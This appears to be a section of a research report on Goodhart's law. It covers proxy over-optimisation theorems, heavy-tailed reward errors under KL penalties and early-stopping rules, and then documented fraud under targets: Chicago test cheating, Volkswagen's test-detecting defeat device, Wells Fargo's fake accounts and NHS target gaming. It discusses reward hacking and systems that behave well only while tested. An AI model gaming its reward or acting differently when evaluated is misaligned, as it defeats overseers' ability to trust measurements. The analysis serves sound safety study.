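Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They used small simulated worlds, including grids, paths beside a cliff, branching trees and environments with random rules. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a rise followed by a fall. This includes falls of any size, and the worlds are tiny, so the figure does not estimate how often real training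 runs go wrong, but it does show that the effect can occur without a carefully designed example.

### Early stopping and its cost

Each wall slows the growth of the proxy, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a warning. Their method assumes that developers know an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops optimisation when the next step's proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain.

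In the walking example, suppose the developers set θ at 60°, so that sin θ is about 0.87. In the open field, each metre raises the proxy by 1, so the walk continues. Along the wall that runs 60° west of north, each metre would raise it by only 0.5, which is below sin θ, so the walk stops at the wall, where the true reward is at its peak. Along the gentler wall, each metre raises the proxy by 0.94, so the walk continues, as it should.

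Up to the stopping point, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen. If the training method has the slowing property described above, stopping there also gives the best worst-case result. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward.

The rule gives up a lot of true reward because it guards against the worst possibility within the angle. If the true reward had pointed only 20° east of north, following the first wall would still have raised it, but the rule would have stopped the walk anyway. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising" and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

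The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ. Developers might estimate the angle from the way they learned the proxy, or by evaluating the true reward directly, such as through expert judgement. But the angle can change as a system becomes more capable. In the two-strategy model, for example, it jumps from 0° to 180° when ability reaches 5.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), study a different kind of proxy, which includes only some of the features that matter. In their model, each feature has a lower limit, and increasing any feature uses up some of a limited resource. The proxy rises with each feature it includes. They prove that if optimisation settles at the highest possible proxy value, every omitted feature ends up at its lower limit.

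The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its lower limit when the proxy was at its maximum, reducing that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free part of the budget. Using the freed budget to increase an included feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* examines this model closely and illustrates it with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. The best possible state has x = y = 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. The proxy is happiness alone, and its maximum is at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value is 4.25.

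Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a value of 6, and beauty falls only when raising happiness requires beauty's share of the budget.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there is money to spare, and the true value rises. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, until the final 0.08 of happiness requires giving up a whole unit of beauty. The decline steepens without any change of strategy, as in Wentworth's nail factory. The theorem does not guarantee even this pattern, because it covers only the end state and makes no assumption about the path.

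Optimising the proxy can raise the true value even when the omitted features are lost. For example, if the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, maximising happiness raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. To establish when optimisation can cause harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *Compactness*. Roughly, it means that if a feature could fall forever, with no lower limits, the true value would eventually drop below any level, however well the freed resources were used. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy of this kind and every level of true value, some omitted feature's lower limit could be set low enough for optimisation to end at or below that level.

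Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because harm follows only if the lower limit is low enough, and the real limit may not be. The world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 satisfies Compactness but ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor. One could squeeze the values in the example into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than others. Maximising happiness would still lead to the same bad state, but Compactness would no longer hold.

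He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its lower limit. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best possible state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its lower limit now, and every possible state in which it is at that limit is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

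Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance. Only the start at x = 3 and y = 3 satisfies Actual Balance, since no state without beauty has a value above 4.25. From there, maximising happiness gives 1.75 less value than doing nothing and 2.40 less than the best possible state. Finding and maximising the true value instead is therefore worthwhile only if doing so uses up no more than 2.40 units of value.

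Neth's conditions are an improvement because they concern the actual situation, and an overseer can argue about whether they hold. For a university department that counts publications, for example, Actual Balance means that a department whose papers were all as insignificant as possible would be worse than today's, no matter how many it published, which seems right. But Neth stresses that his results, like the theorem they build on, apply only in the long run. They give no rate, and they allow the true value to fall from the first step.

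All these results also assume that every feature competes with the others for the budget. In a real school, pupils who sleep well probably learn faster, so a head teacher who cared only about test scores would still have a reason to protect their sleep. The proof would not apply to sleep, because reducing it would not free any resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under Compactness, an overseer can reach the best state by repeatedly changing the proxy to include the features that currently matter most and least, while holding the others fixed. Neth points out that this requires the overseer to measure how each feature affects the true value, and that an overseer who could do this would have little need for a proxy.

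### Picking the highest scorers

The simplest model of optimisation has no training or budget. Someone gives each candidate a score, which is its true value V plus an error X, and selects those that score above a threshold. If value and error are both normally distributed, the only problem is that the selected candidates' scores tend to overstate their true value. A higher threshold still selects better candidates on average.

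With other distributions, a higher threshold can be useless or worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and an earlier post from the same project, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, show that the outcome depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger and larger errors become rarer. The post assumes that value and error are independent, so that knowing a candidate's true value gives no information about its error. It then has two main results:

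- If the error has a light tail, one that shrinks faster than an exponential, the average true value of the selected candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises (provided that the true value has no upper limit itself).
- If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the selected candidates eventually returns to the average for all candidates. Selection then achieves nothing.

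If value and error both follow standard normal distributions, a total score of 6 is about 8,100 times more likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 than from an error of 6 alone, because one extreme draw is much rarer than two moderate ones. The opposite happens if both follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the likelihood of x is proportional to exp(−√|x|). A total of 100 is then about 63 times more likely to come from a single draw of 100 than from two draws of 50. High scorers therefore have either a huge value or a huge error, and if huge errors are more common than huge values, nearly all high scorers have a huge error.

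Kwa and colleagues extend this to training with a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its original behaviour. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies that barely differ from the original model get an arbitrarily high reward and are no better than it.

Suppose that the chance of a reward above r is 1 in r², which gives the original model an average reward of 2. One answer in a trillion then has a reward above a million. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average reward of about 2,000. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02, because it nearly always behaves the same way. If rewards instead followed a standard normal distribution, an average of 2,000 would require a divergence of at least 2 million.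 A small divergence is reassuring only if extreme rewards are very rare.

Kwa and colleagues also tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. They warn that later sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

### A worked case

The theorems describe the limit as the threshold rises without bound. At the thresholds people actually use, the outcome can be very different. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution and 1 candidate in 1,000, regardless of true value, has an error of +10, while the others have no error.

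| Threshold | Candidates selected | Share with the error | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 42 | 4% | 2.69 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1 in 426 | 43% | 6.14 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1 in 969 | 97% | 9.82 | 0.13 |

The average true value peaks at about 2.44, when the threshold is also about 2.44. As the threshold rises further, the average falls almost to zero, the average for a random choice. Only about 3 in 100,000 candidates deserve a score above 4, whereas almost all of the candidates with the error score above 4. The change is smooth, but most of it happens between thresholds of 3 and 4.

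An error that never exceeds 10 is light-tailed, so the favourable theorem applies, and the average true value does eventually recover. Above a threshold of 12, every selected candidate has the error but must also have a true value of at least 2, and the average is back at 2.37. However, only 1 candidate in 44,000 passes that threshold. Selecting 1 in 1,000 would yield almost no true value, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees unlimited value only as the threshold keeps rising.

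Unlike in the two-strategy model, the score gives some warning in this case. It more than triples between thresholds of 2 and 4, and the selected candidates bunch around 10. An overseer would be suspicious if they knew that true values rarely exceed 4. Otherwise, they might think the search had finally found the exceptional candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach related conclusions using a different measure, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

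El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain the strong form when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which errors that exceed a threshold do so, on average, by an amount proportional to it. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so it tends to pass by more. With one setting of the power law, candidates that pass a threshold of 3 score 5 on average if their true value is 0, but only 4.33 if it is 1. Among candidates that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to those with the lowest true values. In the paper's plot, the average true value rises, then falls sharply, and ends where it would have been without any selection.

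The results also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when the proxy has such errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates is 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be harmful. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of about 0.99995. A proxy that tracks the goal very closely in ordinary data can therefore fail under quite modest selection.

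### When the errors depend on the value

These results about selection all assume that value and error are independent, which they seldom are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges this and gives the example that more complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to judge. A reader's comment under the post adds that smiles are ordinarily a good sign of happiness, but would have nothing to do with it in a world full of artificial smiling faces. Similarly, an expert can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one, but not if the proposal contains manipulation too clever for the expert to notice. Such errors result systematically from the strategy rather than from random noise.

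Independence guarantees that selection is never worse than a random choice. Without it, even an unbiased scorer can do worse. Suppose that true value again follows a standard normal distribution, and that the scorer makes errors only on candidates with true values between −2 and −1. These errors are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Candidates who score above thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 then have average true values of 1.57, 0.53 and −0.97 respectively. Selection at the highest threshold is therefore worse than a random choice, which would give an average of zero.

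El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting on a proxy can make the true goal worse without limit. In their example, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity.

Even the advice to prefer lighter tails can fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse an example in which the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and the error's distribution depends on the goal. The average true value falls to zero, the lowest level possible in their example, and it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. When the error is independent of the goal, a heavier tail makes the problem worse. One therefore has to know which candidates have the errors,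 as well as how large the errors are and how often extreme ones occur.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, at least for general-purpose AI, nobody can calculate the difference between the proxy and the goal, let alone the tail of that difference, because nobody can write down everything that people want from such a system. The proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and the difference can grow along any of them. They conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions.

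This argument is partly sound, because none of the theorems above gives the breaking point from the proxy scores alone. They all require information about the goal. Karwowski and colleagues need a limit on the angle between proxy and goal, Neth's conditions depend on how much the omitted features matter, and the selection results require the joint distribution of value and error.

But this doesn't mean the breaking point is impossible to find. People can often judge individual cases even when they can't define the goal, as the English patients did when they reported how long they had waited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat finding a practical stopping rule as an open problem rather than an impossible one. The claim that harm is the default is also a judgement about what real errors are like, and no theorem establishes it.

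What an overseer learns from measuring the goal depends heavily on which candidates they measure. In the worked case, an overseer who checked 100 candidates chosen at random would probably find no errors, while one who checked 100 selected above a threshold of 3 would find about 43. The second check finds more because selection has concentrated the errors above the threshold, so it can't be made until somebody has applied the selection pressure.

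The theorems also leave out much of what makes strategy shifts dangerous. They assume that the scorer and the goal are fixed, and most of them treat optimisation as a choice from a given set of options. They don't model agents that study the scorer, acquire new skills or learn to hide failed attempts. We need evidence from fraud records and training runs to tell whether people and AI systems under pressure behave like the models.

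## What has fraud under targets looked like?

Four well-documented cases show how people and organisations have responded to the measures used to judge them: test scores in Chicago's schools, exhaust tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars, sales goals at the American bank Wells Fargo, and waiting-time targets in the English health service. The first three involved fraud. The English case was mostly milder gaming, and some of it was only effort drift.

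### Teacher cheating in Chicago

Each May, pupils in Chicago's public elementary schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the results to see how a child was doing. A new chief executive of the school system then attached consequences to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. If it didn't improve enough, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign all the staff. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up.

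The goal was learning, and the honest strategy was to teach. But schools received the exams a week or two before the test, and afterwards staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. A dishonest teacher or administrator had plenty of chances to teach the exact questions or change wrong answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for signs of this in pupils' answers to individual questions from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 700,000 pupil-years.

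Their first sign of cheating is a gain that vanishes. They rank every class by how much its pupils' scores rose this year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and then rank the same pupils' gains in the following year. The class's score for unusual fluctuation is

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then an ordinary 0.5, because the pupils keep most of what they have learned, for a score of 1.15. A class that ranks 0.5 in both years scores 0.5.

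The second sign is unusual strings of answers, because the quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers on many sheets. Jacob and Levitt estimate how likely each pupil was to give each answer, using the pupil's background and scores in other years, and then find the block of identical consecutive answers that was least likely to arise by chance. It is suspicious when fifteen weak pupils all get the hard final questions right, but not when ten bright pupils all get the easy opening ones right.

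Three more measures help catch subtler cheating. The first is how similar the pupils' answers are across the whole test. The second is how much that similarity varies between questions, since a teacher who changes only some answers makes the pupils' answers alike only on those questions. The third is whether pupils miss easy questions but get hard ones right, compared with other pupils with the same total score. The method ranks each class on all four measures and adds the squares of the ranks.

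Both signs can occur innocently, so the final step is to count how often they occur together. If they were unrelated, 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% for both. Jacob and Levitt allow for a slight correlation in ordinary classes, which they estimate from classes with only moderately unusual answers, and they attribute any excess over the expected share to cheating. With these cut-offs, the excess was 1.1% of classes on any one test, and with looser ones it was as high as 2.1%. In a given year, cheating occurred in an estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classes on at least one of the four tests, one in reading and three in mathematics.

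In spring 2002 the school system let the two economists check these indirect estimates. They chose more than 100 classes to take a second test a few weeks after the first, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows the average gain since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
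| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

In mathematics, the likely cheats and the likely good teachers had similar gains on the first test, 30.0 and 28.8, but were about six points apart on the retest. Cheating had hidden poor teaching in the classes in the second row. Their gains had looked close to the city's averages of 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics, but their pupils had made about half the normal progress. Randomly chosen classes kept most of their gains. The school system used the results to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

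Cheating also responded to incentives. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones, where the reforms posed little threat. For a class one standard deviation below the mean, the two policies added about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points to the chance of cheating on a given test, from a base of 1.1%. The threat of replacing staff was enough to have this effect, since the city never did so at any elementary school on probation during these years.

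Smaller details fit the same pattern. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes with pupils from more than one grade, where a teacher would have to doctor two different tests. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was also about 20% more likely when the share of pupils whose scores counted was 10 percentage points higher. Teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, the ones a few extra marks could lift above the norm.

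We would expect this from the two-strategy model, in which cheating starts once people stand to gain more from it than they stand to lose. But cheating in Chicago predated the reforms. It already appears in the data from before 1996, and in a mid-1980s retest, 23 suspect schools did much worse than 17 comparison schools.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants cars to emit little nitrogen oxide, which contributes to smog and is linked to asthma. It couldn't measure every car's emissions on the road, so it relied on a laboratory test. Carmakers were under pressure to pass because they couldn't legally sell a car that exceeded the standard.

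Volkswagen's software detected when one of its diesel cars was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. Regulators call such software a "defeat device". According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the emissions standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxide it allowed. The first notice of violation, issued on 18 September 2015, covered four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that about 482,000 cars in the United States were potentially affected, and cites a newspaper report that the company had admitted using the device.

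The car was as clean on the test bench as the instruments showed, so nobody had to alter a test record, and repeating the test would have produced another pass. The deception was to present the result as evidence of how the car would behave on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by analysing emissions from cars in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* explains that their findings raised questions that led the EPA and California's regulator to discover the software. The excess emissions appeared both in older cars and in newer ones with a different kind of exhaust treatment, so the gap remained even after Volkswagen changed the hardware.

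### Unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo wanted each customer to use several of its products, such as a current account, a savings account and a credit card, but it measured success by counting the products its staff sold. The fullest account of what followed is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), commissioned by the bank's independent directors from the law firm Shearman & Sterling. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) objects that such investigations are only nominally independent. This is a good reason to be cautious about how the directors divide the blame between the managers and themselves, but a weaker reason to doubt the facts that embarrass the bank.

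The retail bank's leaders set goals they expected only half of their regions to meet. They ranked managers by sales, and in some areas senior bankers phoned branches several times a day to ask about the figures. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Staff who admitted misconduct usually blamed the pressure to meet goals and seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors concede these explanations may be partly self-serving, although other evidence supported them.

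The honest strategy was to find customers who needed another product. Some staff instead held back December's sales so that they would count towards a January campaign. Others opened accounts for relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24. Some persuaded customers to take second accounts they had no use for, and others opened accounts without asking the customer. Each year's goal started from the previous year's sales, including the useless accounts, so staff had to open even more of them to show growth.

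The bank had a second measure, the *funding rate*, which was the proportion of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial amount of money. An unwanted account usually stays empty, so a low rate was a warning. But the bank tied pay to this measure too. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if the rate fell below 85%, and by the end of 2013 the rate also affected ordinary bankers' bonuses. Some employees responded with "simulated funding", which meant moving a customer's money from one account to another, or briefly depositing their own, to make the new account look active. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey customers who might complain. One branch lost at least 192 phone numbers this way.

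The fraud was almost invisible in the headline sales figure. In the last quarter of 2013 the bank reported 6.16 products per household, which would have been 6.14 without the accounts that customers never funded. According to Wells Fargo's report, removing every suspect account and credit card would not have changed the figure by more than 0.04 in any quarter. The fakes could decide whether a branch met its daily goal, but they were too few to stand out among the bank's millions of genuine accounts.

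Other figures did show warning signs. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and nearly tripled relative to the number of staff. By then the bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for such misconduct, or 1% of the retail bank's employees. The chief executive took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only employees whom the bank had caught, and only those dismissed in a single year.

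The problem lasted at least 14 years. In 2002, investigators found that nearly all the staff of a Colorado branch had gamed a sales campaign, partly by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. An internal report in 2004 warned that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without gaming them, and recommended reducing or abolishing the goals. After newspaper articles in 2013, a lawsuit by the Los Angeles City Attorney in 2015 and a settlement with regulators in September 2016, the bank abolished the goals in October 2016.

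Wells Fargo's $185 million settlement concerned as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Most of these were among 1,534,280 deposit accounts that the regulator said "may not have been authorized". Consultants had identified them by their transaction patterns, so the number that were actually unauthorised could be lower. There is firmer evidence that the bank dismissed about 5,300 people between 2011 and early 2016.

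### English hospital and ambulance targets

In the 2000s, the government set targets for how quickly the English health service should treat patients, and put heavy pressure on managers to meet them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as targets combined with "an element of terror". It argues that the system rested on the assumptions that a part of performance could stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming didn't matter.

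One target was to reduce the longest wait for a hospital admission from about 18 months in 2000 to six months by the end of 2005. *Space, place and (waiting) time* describes harassing phone calls from the Department of Health to hospital managers. Waiting times began to fall, but research found little increase in the amount of treatment. Hospitals were meeting the targets by admitting the patients who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs.

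Ambulance services had to reach the most urgent calls (category A) within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* lists several consequences. Urgent requests from family doctors didn't count as category A, so services could give them lower priority. Some services allegedly stationed their ambulances in densely populated areas, where they could reach most calls in time, at the expense of rural patients. Staff commonly complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving their life counted as a failure. Services also had some discretion over which calls were category A, and some "corrected" response times by hand.

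Moving an ambulance to a city is effort drift, because it still helps people there. Relabelling a call to improve the figures is gaming. Changing a recorded time is proper if the clock was wrong, but it is fraud if someone knowingly enters a false time.

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* explains that when reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four possible outcomes has occurred, only one of which is "all is well". The survey of emergency patients described earlier was useful because it didn't depend on the hospitals' own records.

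The targets did achieve something. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE summary of Bevan's research, has no doubt that they worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". Hospitals also couldn't always produce the required number. A 2004 target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge at least 95% of patients within four hours. Most departments have missed it in most periods since 2016, according to *Service evaluation of 'GP at Door' of accident and emergency services*. They would presumably have kept meeting it if gaming had been easy and unlimited.

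### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the new strategy serve the goal? | One decision or many? | Documented period | Evidence from outside the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | No | Many, with some clustering in schools | 1993–2002, with earlier cases in the 1980s | Answer patterns, later scores and a controlled retest |
| Volkswagen | Only during the test | A common design in about 482,000 cars | Model years 2009–2015 | Emissions from cars in use |
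| Wells Fargo | Sometimes at first, but not once staff faked accounts | Thousands of employees | 2002–2016 | Funding rates, complaints and press reports |
| England | Often in part | Many services and managers | Mainly the 2000s | A patient survey, inspections and activity data |

By the definitions used here, Chicago's altered answer sheets, Volkswagen's software and Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts were all fraud. The bank's unneeded second accounts were gaming if the customer had agreed to them, unless they were sold with a lie, which would also be fraud. Another borderline practice occurred in Chicago, where nearly every pupil's sheet in many classes ended in a long string of the same letter because somebody had filled in the blanks. Jacob and Levitt left this out of their estimates, partly because a teacher could claim to have told the pupils to guess that way.

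The cases differ most in how many people had to change their minds. Volkswagen's software put the same strategy into every affected car, so the company could introduce cheating across a fleet in one model year. At Wells Fargo, methods spread as employees moved between branches, and the funding rate fell over seven years. Because that rate is a group average, its slow decline doesn't show whether each employee began committing fraud abruptly or worked up to it from something smaller, such as opening an unnecessary savings account for a cousin. The next section describes experiments on individuals, which are better suited to distinguishing these two patterns.

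In Chicago, a class was about ten times as likely to cheat on a given test if it cheated on one of the other three, and about 50 times as likely if it cheated on all three, compared with a class that cheated on none of them. This suggests that people who began to falsify answers often adopted cheating as a general strategy, though it doesn't show how quickly they did so.

In all four cases, the useful evidence came from something other than the target figure, but having that evidence was not always enough. Wells Fargo's managers could see the falling funding rate and the rising number of dismissals, but they treated useless accounts as a normal by-product of selling and blamed individual employees for the rest. After the first newspaper article, in late 2013, the bank paused its proactive monitoring for sales misconduct because senior staff worried about the number of dismissals and wanted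 to look for the cause. Volkswagen's regulators, by contrast, investigated once they had results from road tests.

### The frauds nobody found

Exposed frauds are a selected sample, so they probably give a distorted picture of fraud. Jacob and Levitt measured part of this distortion by altering real answer sheets and running their cheating-detection method on them. When they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the cheating only 4% of the time. When they changed six consecutive answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases. When they scattered the changes at random instead, the two rates were 2% and 34%. The method reliably caught only extreme cheating, such as six changed answers for every pupil.

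Suppose that 100 classes cheat lightly and 100 cheat heavily, and that the method catches 4 of the light cases and 55 of the heavy ones. Heavy cheating would then make up 93% of the known cases, but only half of all cases. Anyone who studied only the known cases would think that teachers who cheat nearly always do it on a large scale. A similar bias could make strategy shifts look more sudden and complete than they usually are, because small or partial shifts leave less evidence.

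The method can also miss cheating that continues from year to year. It looks for gains that vanish, and they may not vanish if the pupils' next teacher also cheats. Its main estimate also includes few classes like those in the second row of the retest table, where cheating raised poor results only to an ordinary level. The method was much less likely to flag an innocent teacher. In a simulation where good teaching raised scores by six questions for half the class, this happened only 2% of the time.

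Most collections of scandals also leave out people who faced the same pressure and didn't cheat. The Chicago study is unusual because it covers nearly all the city's classes in the tested grades, whether or not anyone suspected them, so we know that most classes showed no sign of cheating and that the reforms had no noticeable effect on the stronger ones. We can't use the Volkswagen case to estimate what proportion of carmakers would cheat under the same rules, or the dismissals at Wells Fargo to estimate what proportion of its bankers cheated.

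Selection also affects the finding that outside evidence exposed the fraud in every case. A fraud that no available measure detects never enters the records, so nearly all known cases would fit this finding however often outside evidence fails. The four cases show that a retest, a road test or a patient survey can reveal what a targeted measure misses, but not how often a policy of auditing would succeed.

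## Do people slide into fraud or jump?

Fraud records mostly describe groups, so they seldom show how an individual started. Psychologists have studied this by giving people repeated chances to cheat. Some of their experiments suggest that people start small and get worse. Others suggest that people are more willing to be seriously dishonest when the chance comes suddenly.

### A bribe in one step or two

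*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with a game about construction contracts. The player heads a company and, in each of five rounds, bids up to $50,000 against a rival for a contract worth $120,000. A public official gives the contract to the higher bidder, or splits it if the bids are equal. Ties are likely because both companies can bid the maximum, so the player can gain by bribing the official to break them in the player's favour.

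In the abrupt condition, players could invite the official on a private holiday and win every later tie. In the gradual condition, they could first invite the official to a banquet for a smaller advantage, then add the holiday for the full one. Both routes cost the same in total. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers helped to write, puts the banquet's advantage at half of later ties, but the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* puts it at a quarter of later rounds.

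In the first experiment, 86 students played against a computer program, which also controlled the official. Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition than in the gradual one. This is a ratio of odds, not of the shares of players who offered the holiday. If half the players in the abrupt condition had offered it, for example, the ratio would imply that about 17% did in the gradual condition.

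The other three experiments found the same pattern. One added a condition in which the second bribe was milder than the first, another paid players real money in proportion to their winnings, and the last used human players in every role and raised the stakes. One of the three was also larger and run online. In all four experiments, players rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so they knew it was worse. Köbis and his co-authors suggest that one bad act is easier to reconcile with being a good person than two.

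The rules of the game may explain part of the difference. *Who Doesn't?* describes an earlier version in which only players who had taken the minor corrupt step faced the severe one. The gradual condition seems to have worked the same way, so a player could offer the holiday only after agreeing to the banquet. Suppose each player has a 50% chance of agreeing to any bribe, regardless of earlier choices. Then 50% offer the holiday in the abrupt condition and 25% in the gradual one. The odds are three times higher in the abrupt condition, even though the banquet hasn't changed anyone's willingness to offer the holiday.

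So the experiments show that some people will commit a serious offence at the first opportunity, without smaller ones to prepare them, but they don't show that a small bribe puts people off a large one.

### Small lies that grow

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, found that people behaved more dishonestly when they were led into it gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments. In it, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers identify who had cheated. One group earned $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned $2.50 throughout, and a third earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the last. The group whose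 pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

The results of this experiment and the bribery game don't contradict each other, because the two studies tested different things. Everyone in the experiment eventually faced the largest temptation, whether or not they had cheated before, so it tested whether small temptations make people more likely to give in to a large one. The bribery game compared how many people would take one corrupt step with how many would take two.

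Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, asked people to advise a partner on how many pennies were in a jar. When advisers could earn more by overestimating, their exaggerations grew with repetition. The researchers scanned the brains of 25 advisers and found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less over time. They took this as a sign that people get used to lying. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, called this possibility intriguing but said the brain result needed replication in a larger sample.

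Later experiments suggest that escalation depends on how people are paid. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students roll a computerised die 20 times and write down the results, with higher numbers earning more. When only one randomly chosen round counted, as in the pennies experiment, lying increased over the rounds. When every round counted, it rose and then fell. The researchers forced both fitted curves to start at zero, which builds in an early rise, but a separate test also found that the trends differed between the two groups. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier 20-round experiment that paid for every round, in which cheating increased only when people knew they had reached their last chance. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports that dishonesty declined slightly over time in an experiment that paid for every correct trial.

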